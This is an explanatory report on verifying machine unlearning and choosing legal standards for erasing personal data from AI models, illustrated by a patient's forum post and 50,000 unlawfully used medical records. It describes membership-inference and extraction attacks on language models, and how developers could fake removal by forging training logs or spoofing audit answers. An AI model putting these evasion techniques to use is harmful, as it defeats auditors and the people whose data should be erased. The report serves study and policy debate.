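The Irish Data Protection Commission also took over the Norwegian case, which noyb listed as pending after a year and eight months. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its five years of supervising AI. The chapter of observations on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or erasure.

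## How anyone could verify that influence was removed

If a data protection authority ordered a developer to remove Helen's diagnosis from its model, someone would have to check that the developer had done it. Helen could only question the chatbot. An auditor might get access to the model itself, and a court would want to know how often the auditor's method gives the wrong answer. Kolpakov writes in *The AI right to unlearn* that researchers have tried to create benchmarks for verifying erasure but still do not agree on what counts as success.

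Evidence could come from the finished model or from the process that produced it. Most checks test the model, because this requires no records of how the developer trained it.

### What a membership test can tell

Membership inference relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text that wasn't in the data. A simple test measures the model's loss on Helen's post and flags the post as training data if the loss is low enough. But a post of common phrases has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which accounts for this. The tester trains many comparison models, some with the post and some without it, and checks which group the model under test resembles more.

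A good test has a high hit rate, which is the share of training texts it flags, and a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of other texts it flags. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), most existing tests on fine-tuned language models had hit rates of 14% to 18% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

Suppose 1,000 people have each asked a developer to remove a post. The developer says it has removed them all, but in 100 cases it failed and the post's influence is unchanged. A test with a hit rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would give these results:

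| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence still there | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Influence removed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Helen learns very little from the test, whichever result she gets. Before the test, the chance that removal had failed in her case was 10%. That chance rises to about 16% (17 ÷ 107) if the test flags her post and falls to about 9% (83 ÷ 893) if it does not.

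Of the 107 flags, 84% are false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to keep this share below a chosen limit. Carlini and colleagues recommend judging tests by their hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. A test with a 5% hit rate at that level would flag five of the 100 failures and about one of the 900 successes, so a flag would be right about 85% of the time. But it would miss 95 failures, and people whose posts it did not flag would still know almost nothing about whether the posts' influence had been removed.

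More computation improves membership tests only to a limited extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. When a model had seen each text once, as is common in large training runs, the test distinguished training texts from other texts less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For one small model, training twice on half as many texts raised the figure from 62% to 74%. They found no correlation between how easily the test detected a text and whether someone could extract it from the model, so a developer has to check for extraction separately.

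For a commercial model, nobody outside the company knows the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring it would require models trained in the same way but without the record. Testing the model on texts published after its training is a poor substitute, because those texts mention later events and differ in other ways. A text can also influence a model through other pages. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list. A model that was never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it would have been trained on reviews and fan pages. The friend's blog could have the same effect in Helen's case.

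The developer could measure the false-alarm rate by training models without Helen's post, but then it could release one of those models and would not need the test.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical dispute before a judge. An auditor accuses a company of training a model on a sensitive record. The company shows that the auditor's test also flags very similar records that were never in the training data. The test can show that the model has memorised something about a group of similar records, but it can't reliably show which of them the company used.

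Extraction is much better evidence, but it can only show that removal failed. If a short prompt makes the model produce the dentist's telephone number, or a long passage word for word, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the demonstration.

### Why finding nothing is not enough

A test may find nothing because it is too weak. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compared a common test, which applies one rule to all the removed records, with a version of LiRA that judges each record separately. Judging records separately was almost always more accurate, so a developer who runs only the common test may report that unlearning succeeded when a better test would show that it had not. Similarly, Hsu and colleagues' altered pictures exposed traces that the originals did not. The tests developers use to evaluate unlearning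 also tend to assume access to the model's internals, according to *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), and Helen lacks that access.

A developer could also fake the removal. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) demonstrates two ways to do this with image classifiers. If the request is to remove a whole category, the developer adjusts only the model's last layer, so that the model gives confused answers about that category. If the request is to remove particular pictures, the developer leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of those pictures. When someone submits one, the developer returns the kind of answer the model gives for a similar picture that was never in the training data. Tests based on outputs accepted about 97% of these false claims.

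Zhou and colleagues propose comparing how the old and new models represent the removed pictures internally, with similar remaining pictures as a control. On average, this method was right in 95% to 99% of cases and caught more than 99% of the deceptions. But it only detects change, so a developer could pass the test by altering how a model represents Helen's data without removing everything it learned from them. An honest removal would fail the test if it left the model unchanged, just as deleting a salary may not alter a rounded average. The auditor also has to trust that the two models are the real ones.

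Another approach is to test the unlearning method and not the individual result. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, describe an audit that works roughly like this:

1. Set aside some batches of data and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the chosen half along with the rest of the data, then use the method to unlearn that half.
3. Have an auditor who sees only the resulting model guess which batches were in the chosen half.
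4. Repeat this many times and count the correct guesses.

If the method leaves no trace, the auditor will guess correctly about half the time. Higher accuracy gives a lower bound on ε, the number in the definition of certified removal that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. In tests on small photographs and Shakespeare's text, the bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee and often above 50 for methods without one, including gradient ascent. An ε of 50 offers no meaningful protection, because it would allow some outcomes to be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as after retraining.

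The audit can refute a developer's claim but cannot prove it, because it gives only a lower bound on ε, and the true value may be far higher. It also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which would take a great deal of compute for a large language model.

### One set of weights, two possible histories

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that no test of the weights could ever settle the matter:

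1. Developers usually train models in batches, and each step depends only on the average gradient of the batch.
2. Two different batches can have the same average gradient, or almost the same.
3. A developer can therefore go through its training log and replace every batch that contains a certain record with a batch that does not contain it but would have produced nearly the same step.
4. The altered log leads to the same weights as the real one.
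5. The weights therefore fit a history with the record and a history without it, so nobody can tell from them whether the developer removed the record's influence.

Suppose a larger firm trains the salary model on two salaries at a time, and the current prediction is 50. One batch contains salaries of 30 and 110, which average 70. The gradient is 2 × (50 − 70) = −40, and with a step size of 0.1 the prediction rises to 54. A batch with salaries of 60 and 80 has the same average, so it also raises the prediction to 54. If the employee who earns 110 asks for erasure, the firm can replace 30 and 110 with 60 and 80 in its log and keep the model.

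A log of this kind is otherwise sensible evidence, because it contains the parameters before and after each step and the batch used, so a regulator can recompute any step and compare the results. The regulator has to accept tiny differences, because processors round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues tried to stay within that tolerance while replacing batches used to train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled random batches and found replacements whose steps differed from the originals by only about 10⁻⁶ when each batch contained 1,000 images. They also proved that the chance of finding a replacement within any given tolerance approaches 100% as batches grow, provided the data come from the same source.

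"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can support only the claim that it ran a particular algorithm designed so that outsiders can check it.

They use this argument to object to definitions that a developer can satisfy by doing nothing, and they apply the objection to approximate unlearning in general. The criticism is fair for methods that measure success by how close the parameters are to those of a retrained model. It applies less to certified removal because that guarantee already concerns the procedure, though someone still has to verify that the developer followed it.

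The argument is about proving that influence is absent, so it would not help a developer whose model still completes the dentist's telephone number. An alternative training history without the dentist's page might cast doubt on where the number came from, but the model would still contain it.

### Whether a false history is feasible

Finding a replacement is easy for the salary model because it has only one parameter. In a large network, the new batch has to produce the right change in every parameter at once.

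*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, meaning no other batch could have produced it. Every step sampled in the experiments met these conditions, including steps the earlier method would have counted as forgeable. The two results differ largely because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error and this paper allows none. Even small errors grow during the rest of training until the final models are visibly different. Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to resolve disputes over training data.

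A regulator can realistically demand zero error only if it has the original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues therefore measured how much error honest recomputation produces in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). At standard precision, honestly recomputing a training step changed the parameters by at most about 10⁻⁶. When a forger replaced an entire batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the error from honest recomputation. A regulator who knows the normal range would notice an error that large immediately.

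An erasure request, however, often concerns a single record, so the forger can leave the rest of the batch unchanged. In that case, the errors ranged from about ten times the honest error to nearly 100,000 times. When training used a less precise number format to save time, some errors were no larger than the honest ones. The forger still has to find a replacement for every batch that contains the record, which is hardest early in training, when the record has a large effect. Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forgeries cannot fool an informed regulator. This is convincing when the forger replaces whole batches, but less so when the forger replaces one record in a large batch.

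The regulator also has to choose how much error to tolerate when recomputing a developer's log. In one example, the regulator's own graphics processor normally produces errors of 10⁻⁸, but an honest developer used another type, and recomputing its log gives errors of up to 10⁻⁶. A regulator that set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ would reject the honest log. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let that log pass, but would also allow forged logs to contain errors a hundred times larger.

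Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the problem theoretically. They show that the share of possible records that could stand in for a given one shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2)

Here ε is the permitted error in the gradient (not the ε of certified removal), *d* is how many numbers make up a record, and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 100 and ε is 0.01, the result is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who picked records at random would almost certainly never find a replacement. A forger would have to construct unusual data, which an auditor could look for with statistical tests.

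But web data is full of near-copies, unlike a random sample of possible records. Thudi and colleagues prove that a sufficiently similar record produces a similar training step, so the replacement for a widely copied post might look normal.

A developer could also cheat without falsifying the log. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a developer who retrains without the record but chooses batches of the remaining data whose gradients closely match those of the removed record. The model still encodes the information, and recomputing the log does not expose the cheating because every step in it is genuine. An auditor could make this harder by setting the order of the data before retraining starts.

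### Checking without keeping the record

An auditor who wants to test whether Helen's post still influences the model usually needs the post. *SMS* (2025) states the task formally. If *M* is the model, *U* the unlearning method and *D*ₑ the data to be removed, a verification method *V* should give

*V*(*M*, *D*ₑ) = 1 and *V*(*U*(*M*), *D*ₑ) = 0

The removed data appear in both conditions. To run the second check, a developer must keep a copy of the post, which means the post has not been fully erased. Zhou and colleagues' internal comparison also requires the old model, which contains everything the developer was supposed to remove.

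If Helen has her own copy, she could lend it to an auditor, who would run the tests and then delete it. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator whom users trust could bear the cost of verification. Lending a copy would work for a forum post, but not when someone does not know which pages about them a company collected. It would also mean that one more organisation learns about Helen's illness.

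The developer could keep only a hash, a short code calculated from a file and designed so that nobody can work back from it to the file. By comparing hashes, an auditor could confirm that a new training set does not contain the same file. But changing one comma produces a completely different hash, so the auditor would miss near-copies. The auditor also cannot test a model with a hash, because the test needs the text itself. A hash does not even keep a telephone number secret, since a computer can quickly hash all ten million seven-digit numbers and find the match.

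Planted records avoid more of these problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher add a random string to each page before anyone collects it. Suppose the patients' forum gives every post a random nine-digit number, hidden in the page's code. To check whether a model has trained on Helen's post, an auditor compares how likely the model finds her number with how likely it finds the alternatives. If the model has never seen the number, the chance that it ranks among the top *k* of *N* possible numbers is at most

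*k* ÷ *N*

With a billion possible numbers, a number would rank in the top 1,000 by luck at most once in a million times. Ordinary membership tests lack this bound on false alarms, and the auditor can get it without training any models. After Helen's request, the forum can delete the post and keep only the number, which reveals nothing about her illness.

The method works only if the forum planted the numbers before the developer collected the page and the developer did not strip them out. A low rank is again weak evidence, because the model may have learned from the post without memorising the number. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also cite work showing that a dishonest developer can game tests that rely on planted markers. The developer might, for instance, remove the influence of the number but leave that of the post.

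Auditing the method avoids the dilemma, because the auditor can use invented data. But a good result would not show that the developer applied the method to Helen's post.

### Evidence about the process

If an auditor cannot tell from the weights where they came from, the auditor has to examine how the developer produced them. The simplest way is to repeat the training, which takes about as much computing power as the developer used. Because different processors can round numbers differently, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer record how its processor rounded numbers in doubtful cases, so that an auditor with different hardware can get the same result. A dishonest developer could influence *n* of these decisions and choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models, but all of them would come from the agreed data.

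Cryptography can replace some of this work with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a calculation is correct without showing them the data or the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, build such a proof around a row of ones and zeros that determines which data count. For the four salaries in the original example, it would look like this:

(1 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 110) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 30

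The firm could prove, without revealing anyone's salary, that it had calculated the new prediction with a zero for the person who left. The same technique can exclude a whole category or one feature of every record. The paper also presents what it describes as the first effective defences against forged training histories.

Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. *ZK-APEX* describes earlier systems as impractical because they prove full retraining, so the developer has to compute the proof as well as retrain the model. A proof also covers only the data the developer entered into the calculation. It could show that the developer left out Helen's post, but not that the developer had found the copy on another site. Thudi and colleagues therefore also call for controls on data provenance, meaning reliable records of where the training data came from.

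*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that even a perfect proof of removal does not show that the updated model is the one answering users' questions. A developer could retrain the model, prove it, and still leave the old version running.

The main kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Whom others must trust |
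|---|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts the information | The model contains it | Which source it came from | Almost nobody, since others can repeat it |
| A membership test finds nothing | This test found no trace | Whether a better test would | The tester, and the developer not to fake answers |
| The method passes an audit | The auditor could not refute the method's guarantee | Whether the developer used it in this case | The auditor |
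| An auditor repeats the training | The stated data produce these weights | Whether the data contain other copies | The auditor, and whoever documents the data |
| A cryptographic proof | The same, without showing the data | The same, and whether users get this model | The developer, for the data and the model in use |

Hutson and colleagues recommend exact or certified methods for legally significant requests because they leave "a defensible record" for audits. For Helen, the most convincing evidence would combine the two kinds. An auditor would confirm that the developer retrained without her post, because influence could remain even if no prompt brings it out. The auditor would then try to extract her diagnosis from the live chatbot, in case the developer overlooked a copy of the post or never replaced an old model.

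## Which standard of removal would be adequate

An auditor can confirm that a developer retrained its model without Helen's post, but not whether the developer had to. Lawyers and researchers have proposed or described at least six standards, which range from deleting only the training files to deleting the whole model. Two requests help to compare them:

- Helen, a private person, asks the developer of a large language model to erase the one forum post in which she wrote that she has multiple sclerosis. The developer collected the post lawfully, but she has a valid ground for erasure.
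- A company trained a diagnostic model on the medical records of 50,000 patients, which it had no right to obtain. The records make up most of its training data, and the patients want them erased.

### Deleting the source and excluding it from future training

The least demanding standard leaves the current model alone. The developer deletes Helen's post wherever it is stored and keeps it out of all future training. Kota, in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, reports that this is how privacy teams already handle erasure requests, and defends the practice. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, attaches three conditions:

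- the original training was lawful;
- the request comes from a single person;
- tests already show that the model is not memorising or leaking data.

If any of them fails, Kota would consider retraining the model at a planned update.

The best argument for this position is that a developer can guarantee exclusion today and an auditor can check it, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable enough. Kota also argues that retraining would do little for one person's privacy because their influence is diluted across billions of parameters. That is less convincing, since even a model with billions of parameters can memorise a telephone number from a few pages.

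The position therefore depends mainly on the tests, and a good average result is not enough. Suppose the developer tries to extract a random sample of training texts and succeeds with only 0.1% of them. If the model was trained on one post from each of a million people, the same method would still extract about 1,000 posts. To rely on Kota's third condition, the developer would have to test for Helen's post in particular.

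Kota acknowledges that no regulator has tested the position in enforcement. In the US, the FTC came close in 2023, when it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa voice recordings and misleading parents about deleting them. According to Wilf-Townsend, the order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models, but let it keep the models it had already trained. The FTC thus accepted exclusion, even though the facts it alleged would have failed Kota's first condition.

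The main objection is that exclusion sets no deadline for removing Helen's influence from the current model. If the developer trains a replacement from scratch next spring, her influence will disappear then. If it keeps the model for five years, or builds the next version by training the old parameters further, her influence may remain throughout.

### Documented diligence

Under a standard of diligence, the developer must show that it took suitable steps, whatever the result. The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers writing on Privacy World think the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping amount to such a standard. A developer cannot know everything it collects or undo what a model has learned, but it can document its collection criteria, the sources it excluded, its filters, and the requests it honoured. The lawyers call this "a defensible record of diligence".

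The lawyers do not object to such a standard in principle, because the law often deals with uncertainty by regulating the process. But they want the EDPB to call it a process standard. The name affects what an authority can punish, what a claimant has to prove, and whether developers spend money on documentation or on less intrusive data collection.

Hutson and colleagues discuss a "reasonable effort" standard that also considers results. Regulators might accept a developer's effort as reasonable if the developer used the best available unlearning methods and the model no longer predictably gives out the person's information, even if a remote chance remains that it will. But they expect regulators to find a breach if the model could still produce someone's exact home address.

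Without a check on results, a developer could meet the standard by following every recommended step and still have a model that names Helen's illness. A developer who ignored her request would fail the standard, even if its model had never memorised the post, which would be better for Helen.

A developer can always meet a diligence standard, and an auditor can check documents even when nobody can measure the data's influence on the model. Diligence is therefore useful as evidence that a developer has met some other standard, but a poor substitute for one.

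### No obtainable personal data

A standard could instead require the developer to ensure that nobody can obtain the person's data from the model by any means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB's test of anonymity is similar, but it covers everyone in the training data. For an erasure request, the developer would only need to check whether anyone could obtain that person's data. A model from which someone can obtain the dentist's telephone number is not anonymous, even if nobody can obtain Helen's data from it.

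This standard fits the right to erasure well because the right covers only personal data. In one respect it demands more than retraining does, because it also covers copies that the developer overlooked. If a model retrained without the post still states Helen's diagnosis because it learned it from her friend's blog, the developer has removed the post's influence but has not met the standard.

Extraction methods improve, so a model that withstands every known attack this year may fail next year. The developer would have to keep testing it. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot take them back if the model later fails a test.

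The more basic objection is that the standard ignores how records influence a model that never discloses them. If the diagnostic model never disclosed a patient's record, the company would fully meet the standard and still keep a product it built from records it had no right to use.

### A proven bound on influence

Differential privacy puts a mathematically proven limit on how far any record can affect a model, and the limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) write in their survey of removal methods, *AI model disgorgement*, that it can in many ways be considered the "gold standard". If every record's influence is negligible from the start, the developer has nothing to remove when a request arrives.

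The survey, by researchers at Amazon Web Services and two universities, also explains that such a bound is often not enough because it weakens quickly for groups of records, and one person can have many. If Helen wrote 30 posts about her illness, each with a bound of ε = 0.1, together they could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 20.

The developer could set the bound for each person instead of each record. But it would have to know before training which records belong to the same person, which is difficult if Helen posted under several usernames. The bound would be meaningless for the 50,000 patients as a group.

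A strict bound also prevents a model from learning much from a few examples. If only eight of the 50,000 patients have a certain rare disease, the model may not be able to learn to recognise it. Achille and colleagues warn that this can make models less accurate for underrepresented groups. They also noted in 2024 that nobody had tested differential privacy on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

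A bound is therefore most useful to people with few records and a secret to protect. Developers mostly have to plan for it before training.

### Retraining at fixed intervals

A developer could also collect erasure requests and handle them together the next time it retrains the model. Hutson and colleagues report that some scholars suggest doing this every few months or once a year. Retraining without the records selected for erasure would remove their influence completely, and one training run could serve thousands of people.

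The difficulty with scheduled retraining is the delay. If requests arrive evenly and the developer retrains every six months, people wait three months on average and up to six. The GDPR gives a controller one month to answer a request, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. Only one request in six would be complete within a month, and half would take longer than three. That deadline applies only to the answer, but the GDPR also requires erasure "without undue delay", which is hard to reconcile with a six-month wait.

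Those figures assume that training is instantaneous. If a run takes two months and the developer has to fix the data at the start, everyone waits two months longer. At €10 million per run, the schedules compare as follows:

| A new run starts every | Average wait | Longest wait | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months | €20 million |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | €40 million |
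| month | 2.5 months | 3 months | €120 million |

Only the monthly schedule would fulfil every request within three months. With 10,000 requests a year, it would cost €12,000 per request, compared with €2,000 for the six-month schedule. But a developer that already trains a new model from scratch every six months would pay little more than the cost of finding and removing the data.

Sharded training could shorten the wait. Achille and colleagues report that, in tests on image classifiers, it let them handle a request with as little as 0.3% of the computation needed for full retraining, though the models made more errors. They also note that a retrained model can behave differently from the old one, which may disrupt other companies' products that rely on it. That is a reason to avoid retraining for every request, but companies that use AI models already have to cope with new versions.

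Lawyers disagree about whether Article 17 entitles anyone to retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two positions. Juliussen and colleagues argue that people can demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. France's data protection authority, CNIL, says that the very high cost may justify refusing a request. Both seem to assume a separate training run for each request, where cost matters most. Cost is a much weaker reason to leave Helen's post in the training data for a run the developer was going to do anyway.

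Regulators could let a developer wait until it retrains the model to remove the information, provided an output filter blocks it in the meantime. Britain's data protection authority similarly tolerates erased data remaining in unused backups, although the developer would keep using the model during the wait. A retraining date would also set an end point for relying on the filter, which the EDPB's draft guidelines do not.

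### Whether developers owe what they can do

Aslam and colleagues also base a moral argument for demanding exact removal on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Nobody can demand exact forgetting of people, because they are incapable of it, but developers can achieve it by retraining, so they may owe it. The principle doesn't prove that they do, because being able to do something doesn't create a duty to do it. Most people could give a kidney to a stranger, for example, but few think they are obliged to.

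Which standard is adequate also depends on what counts as being able to meet it. A developer may be able to retrain once a year but not within a month of each request. Aslam and colleagues say that a demand is legitimate only if the agent can meet it "at least in principle". Almost any developer that still has its data could retrain in principle, so this test does not settle how often retraining is reasonable.

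Their main example is Stable Diffusion 2.0. Artists had complained that version 1.5, trained on a huge collection of web images called LAION-5B, could imitate their styles and sometimes closely reproduce their works. Stability AI trained version 2.0 from scratch without explicit images, but its founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed that the company had not removed the artists' works.

Aslam and colleagues suggest that the company may have wanted to preserve the model's performance or please users who liked the images.

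The example is stronger because the artists did not demand a separate training run. Stability AI was retraining anyway, so leaving out their works would have required little extra computing. The company would still have had to find the works, many of which were probably on other people's websites without the artist's name, and the model might also have learned an artist's style from imitators. These difficulties would have made removal incomplete, but they did not justify keeping the works that the company could find.

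So the case supports a duty to honour outstanding requests whenever a developer trains a new model, but not necessarily a duty to retrain for each request. Even exact removal has limits, because copies of the older versions still circulate. Aslam and colleagues ask whether Stability AI should have released version 1.5 at all.

### Deleting the whole model

The strongest standard requires a developer to delete the model. It has been enforced for longer than the others, mainly in the United States. In 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part, from" data it had taken unlawfully from Facebook users.

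The commission used the same approach against Everalbum, the photo storage company. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners approved the final settlement by four votes to none. It required Everalbum to delete:

- the photographs and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts;
- the models and algorithms that it had developed using its users' photographs and videos.

The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company had 90 days to delete the models. According to Weil, another law firm, the company also needs users' consent before it uses their biometric data to develop new models.

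Similar orders followed. The weight-loss company WW International had to delete models it had built with children's data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete models derived from customers' images after its face recognition system wrongly identified customers as criminals. The order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was technically infeasible.

The best argument for this standard is deterrence, since a company that expects to lose its model has much less reason to collect data unlawfully. As Wilf-Townsend recounts, the FTC only fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would leave Google with an algorithm made more valuable by training on those data.

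The main objection is that the orders ignore how much the data contributed. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because one unlawful record in a billion would be enough to require deleting the model. The FTC had used the rule only where deletion was plausibly proportionate, but private claimants may be less restrained. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of all OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. A company facing that risk might pay a large settlement even if the claim were weak.

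Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider whether the company knew it was doing wrong, how the hardship to the company and its users compares with the harm to the claimant, and whether a narrower remedy would work. The patients have a strong case on those criteria, and Helen does not.

The FTC may be moving away from the remedy. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photographs to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete data. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

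Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, deleted the photographs and the models trained on them anyway. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, eight days after the settlement. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from them still exist elsewhere. Deleting a model after 12 years removes its future value, but the company keeps what it has already earned from the model and learned by building it.

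### The two requests under each standard

For Helen and the patients, the standards have these results:

| Standard | Helen's forum post | The 50,000 medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Source deletion and exclusion | Future training leaves out the post. The current model may still state her diagnosis. | The company loses the files but keeps the model. Kota's conditions rule this out as a sufficient response. |
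| Documented diligence | The developer can show what it tried. The result may be no better for Helen. | The company can show what it did after breaking the law. It keeps the model. |
| No obtainable personal data | Nobody can realistically get her diagnosis from the model, whatever text it came from. Harmless influence remains. | No patient's record leaks. The company keeps its gain. |
| A proven bound | The post has almost no effect, if the developer planned for this. Copies and her other posts weaken the protection. | Each patient may be protected, but there is no useful limit for all of them together. |
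| Retraining every six months | The post's influence disappears after three months on average, plus training time. Other texts may still reveal the diagnosis. | The company loses its gain from the records, but can use the old model for months. |
| Deletion of the whole model | The post's influence disappears at once, along with everything the model learned from other people. | The company loses the model at once. Copies and derived models may survive. |

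For Helen, the only advantage of deleting the model over retraining it would be speed, and everyone else would lose the model. In the patients' case, only the last two standards would make the company lose what it gained. Without their records, the company would have too little data to retrain a useful model, so in practice the two remedies would differ mainly in timing.

### Matching the standard to the case

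No single standard suits both requests, so several authors propose choosing one case by case. Hutson and colleagues want the remedy to reflect the risk to people's rights and the seriousness of the violation. A settlement could require more from a company that misused data deliberately than from one that was careless. This approach favors deleting the model in the patients' case and a narrower remedy in Helen's.

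Aslam and colleagues would base the choice of standard on the sensitivity of the data, the potential harm and the legal rights at stake. Regulators might demand something close to exact forgetting for sensitive personal data but accept suppression for some public information.

The two approaches can lead to different standards for Helen's request. The developer broke no law in collecting her post, and it collected only one, so any violation is slight. But the post concerns her health, so Aslam and colleagues' approach favours exact forgetting.

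Sensitivity is a good reason to demand stronger evidence that nobody can obtain a patient's diagnosis from the model. It is a weaker reason to remove influence that reveals nothing, since a harmless change to the parameters is still harmless if it came from a medical text. Sensitivity also depends on the person. A home address is unremarkable for most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner, so a fixed list of sensitive categories would miss some of the most urgent requests.

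Achille and colleagues match the technique to the data. If a company may have to remove a whole collection at once, for instance because a licence expires, it can train a separate component on that collection and later drop the component with almost no extra work. If the diagnostic company had trained a separate component on the hospital's records, a regulator could have ordered it to remove only that component. However, a component trained on a single source may perform poorly because the data are too alike.

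For cases where the developer cannot tell before training which related records it may have to remove together, the paper suggests combining differential privacy with sharding, so that the developer retrains less often and only in part. It also explores replacing the original data with synthetic data that resemble them only in general ways. In its test, a classifier trained on synthetic pictures of flowers was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real photographs, so synthetic data were not yet a practical alternative.

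Hutson and colleagues suggest a way to encourage the planning that these techniques require. A settlement could order a company to remove the data from the model as far as feasible, and "if infeasible, then delete the model". A company that had prepared for removal would then lose little instead of risking the whole model.

This rule works well for the patients, but applying it to Helen's case would be a mistake, because one lawfully collected post could force a developer to destroy a model that millions of people use. That would contradict the proportionality that Hutson and colleagues defend, but they propose the rule for settlements with companies accused of wrongdoing, not for ordinary requests.

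Grasshoff and colleagues question the assumption, implicit in data protection law, that data are either deleted or not. Models learn statistically, so a record's influence can be large, small or too slight to detect. A duty to erase can still be definite, just as a speed limit is a definite number even though speed varies continuously. If a developer can say that it has "partly erased" Helen's post without saying how much of the post's influence remains, a graded standard is no better than a record of the developer's efforts.

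The grading could instead apply to the order and timing of what the developer has to do. For Helen, that might mean the following:

1. The developer immediately stops its chatbot from stating her diagnosis.
2. Within a month, it deletes the post and any copies it can find, tests whether anyone can extract the diagnosis from the model, and tells her the result.
3. If someone can, it removes the diagnosis by a fixed date, by retraining or by another method that passes the same test.
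4. If nobody can, it leaves the post out the next time it trains a model from scratch, and repeats the test if better attacks appear.

The fixed date in the third step distinguishes this approach from leaving a filter in place indefinitely. The time allowed would be a policy choice, and a developer that sells access to a model could reasonably get longer than one that is about to publish the weights, since publication cannot be undone. The fourth step requires little of the developer, but it has no deadline. Someone who believes that people should control every use of their data would still object to that, because the developer could keep using a model that Helen's post had helped to train.
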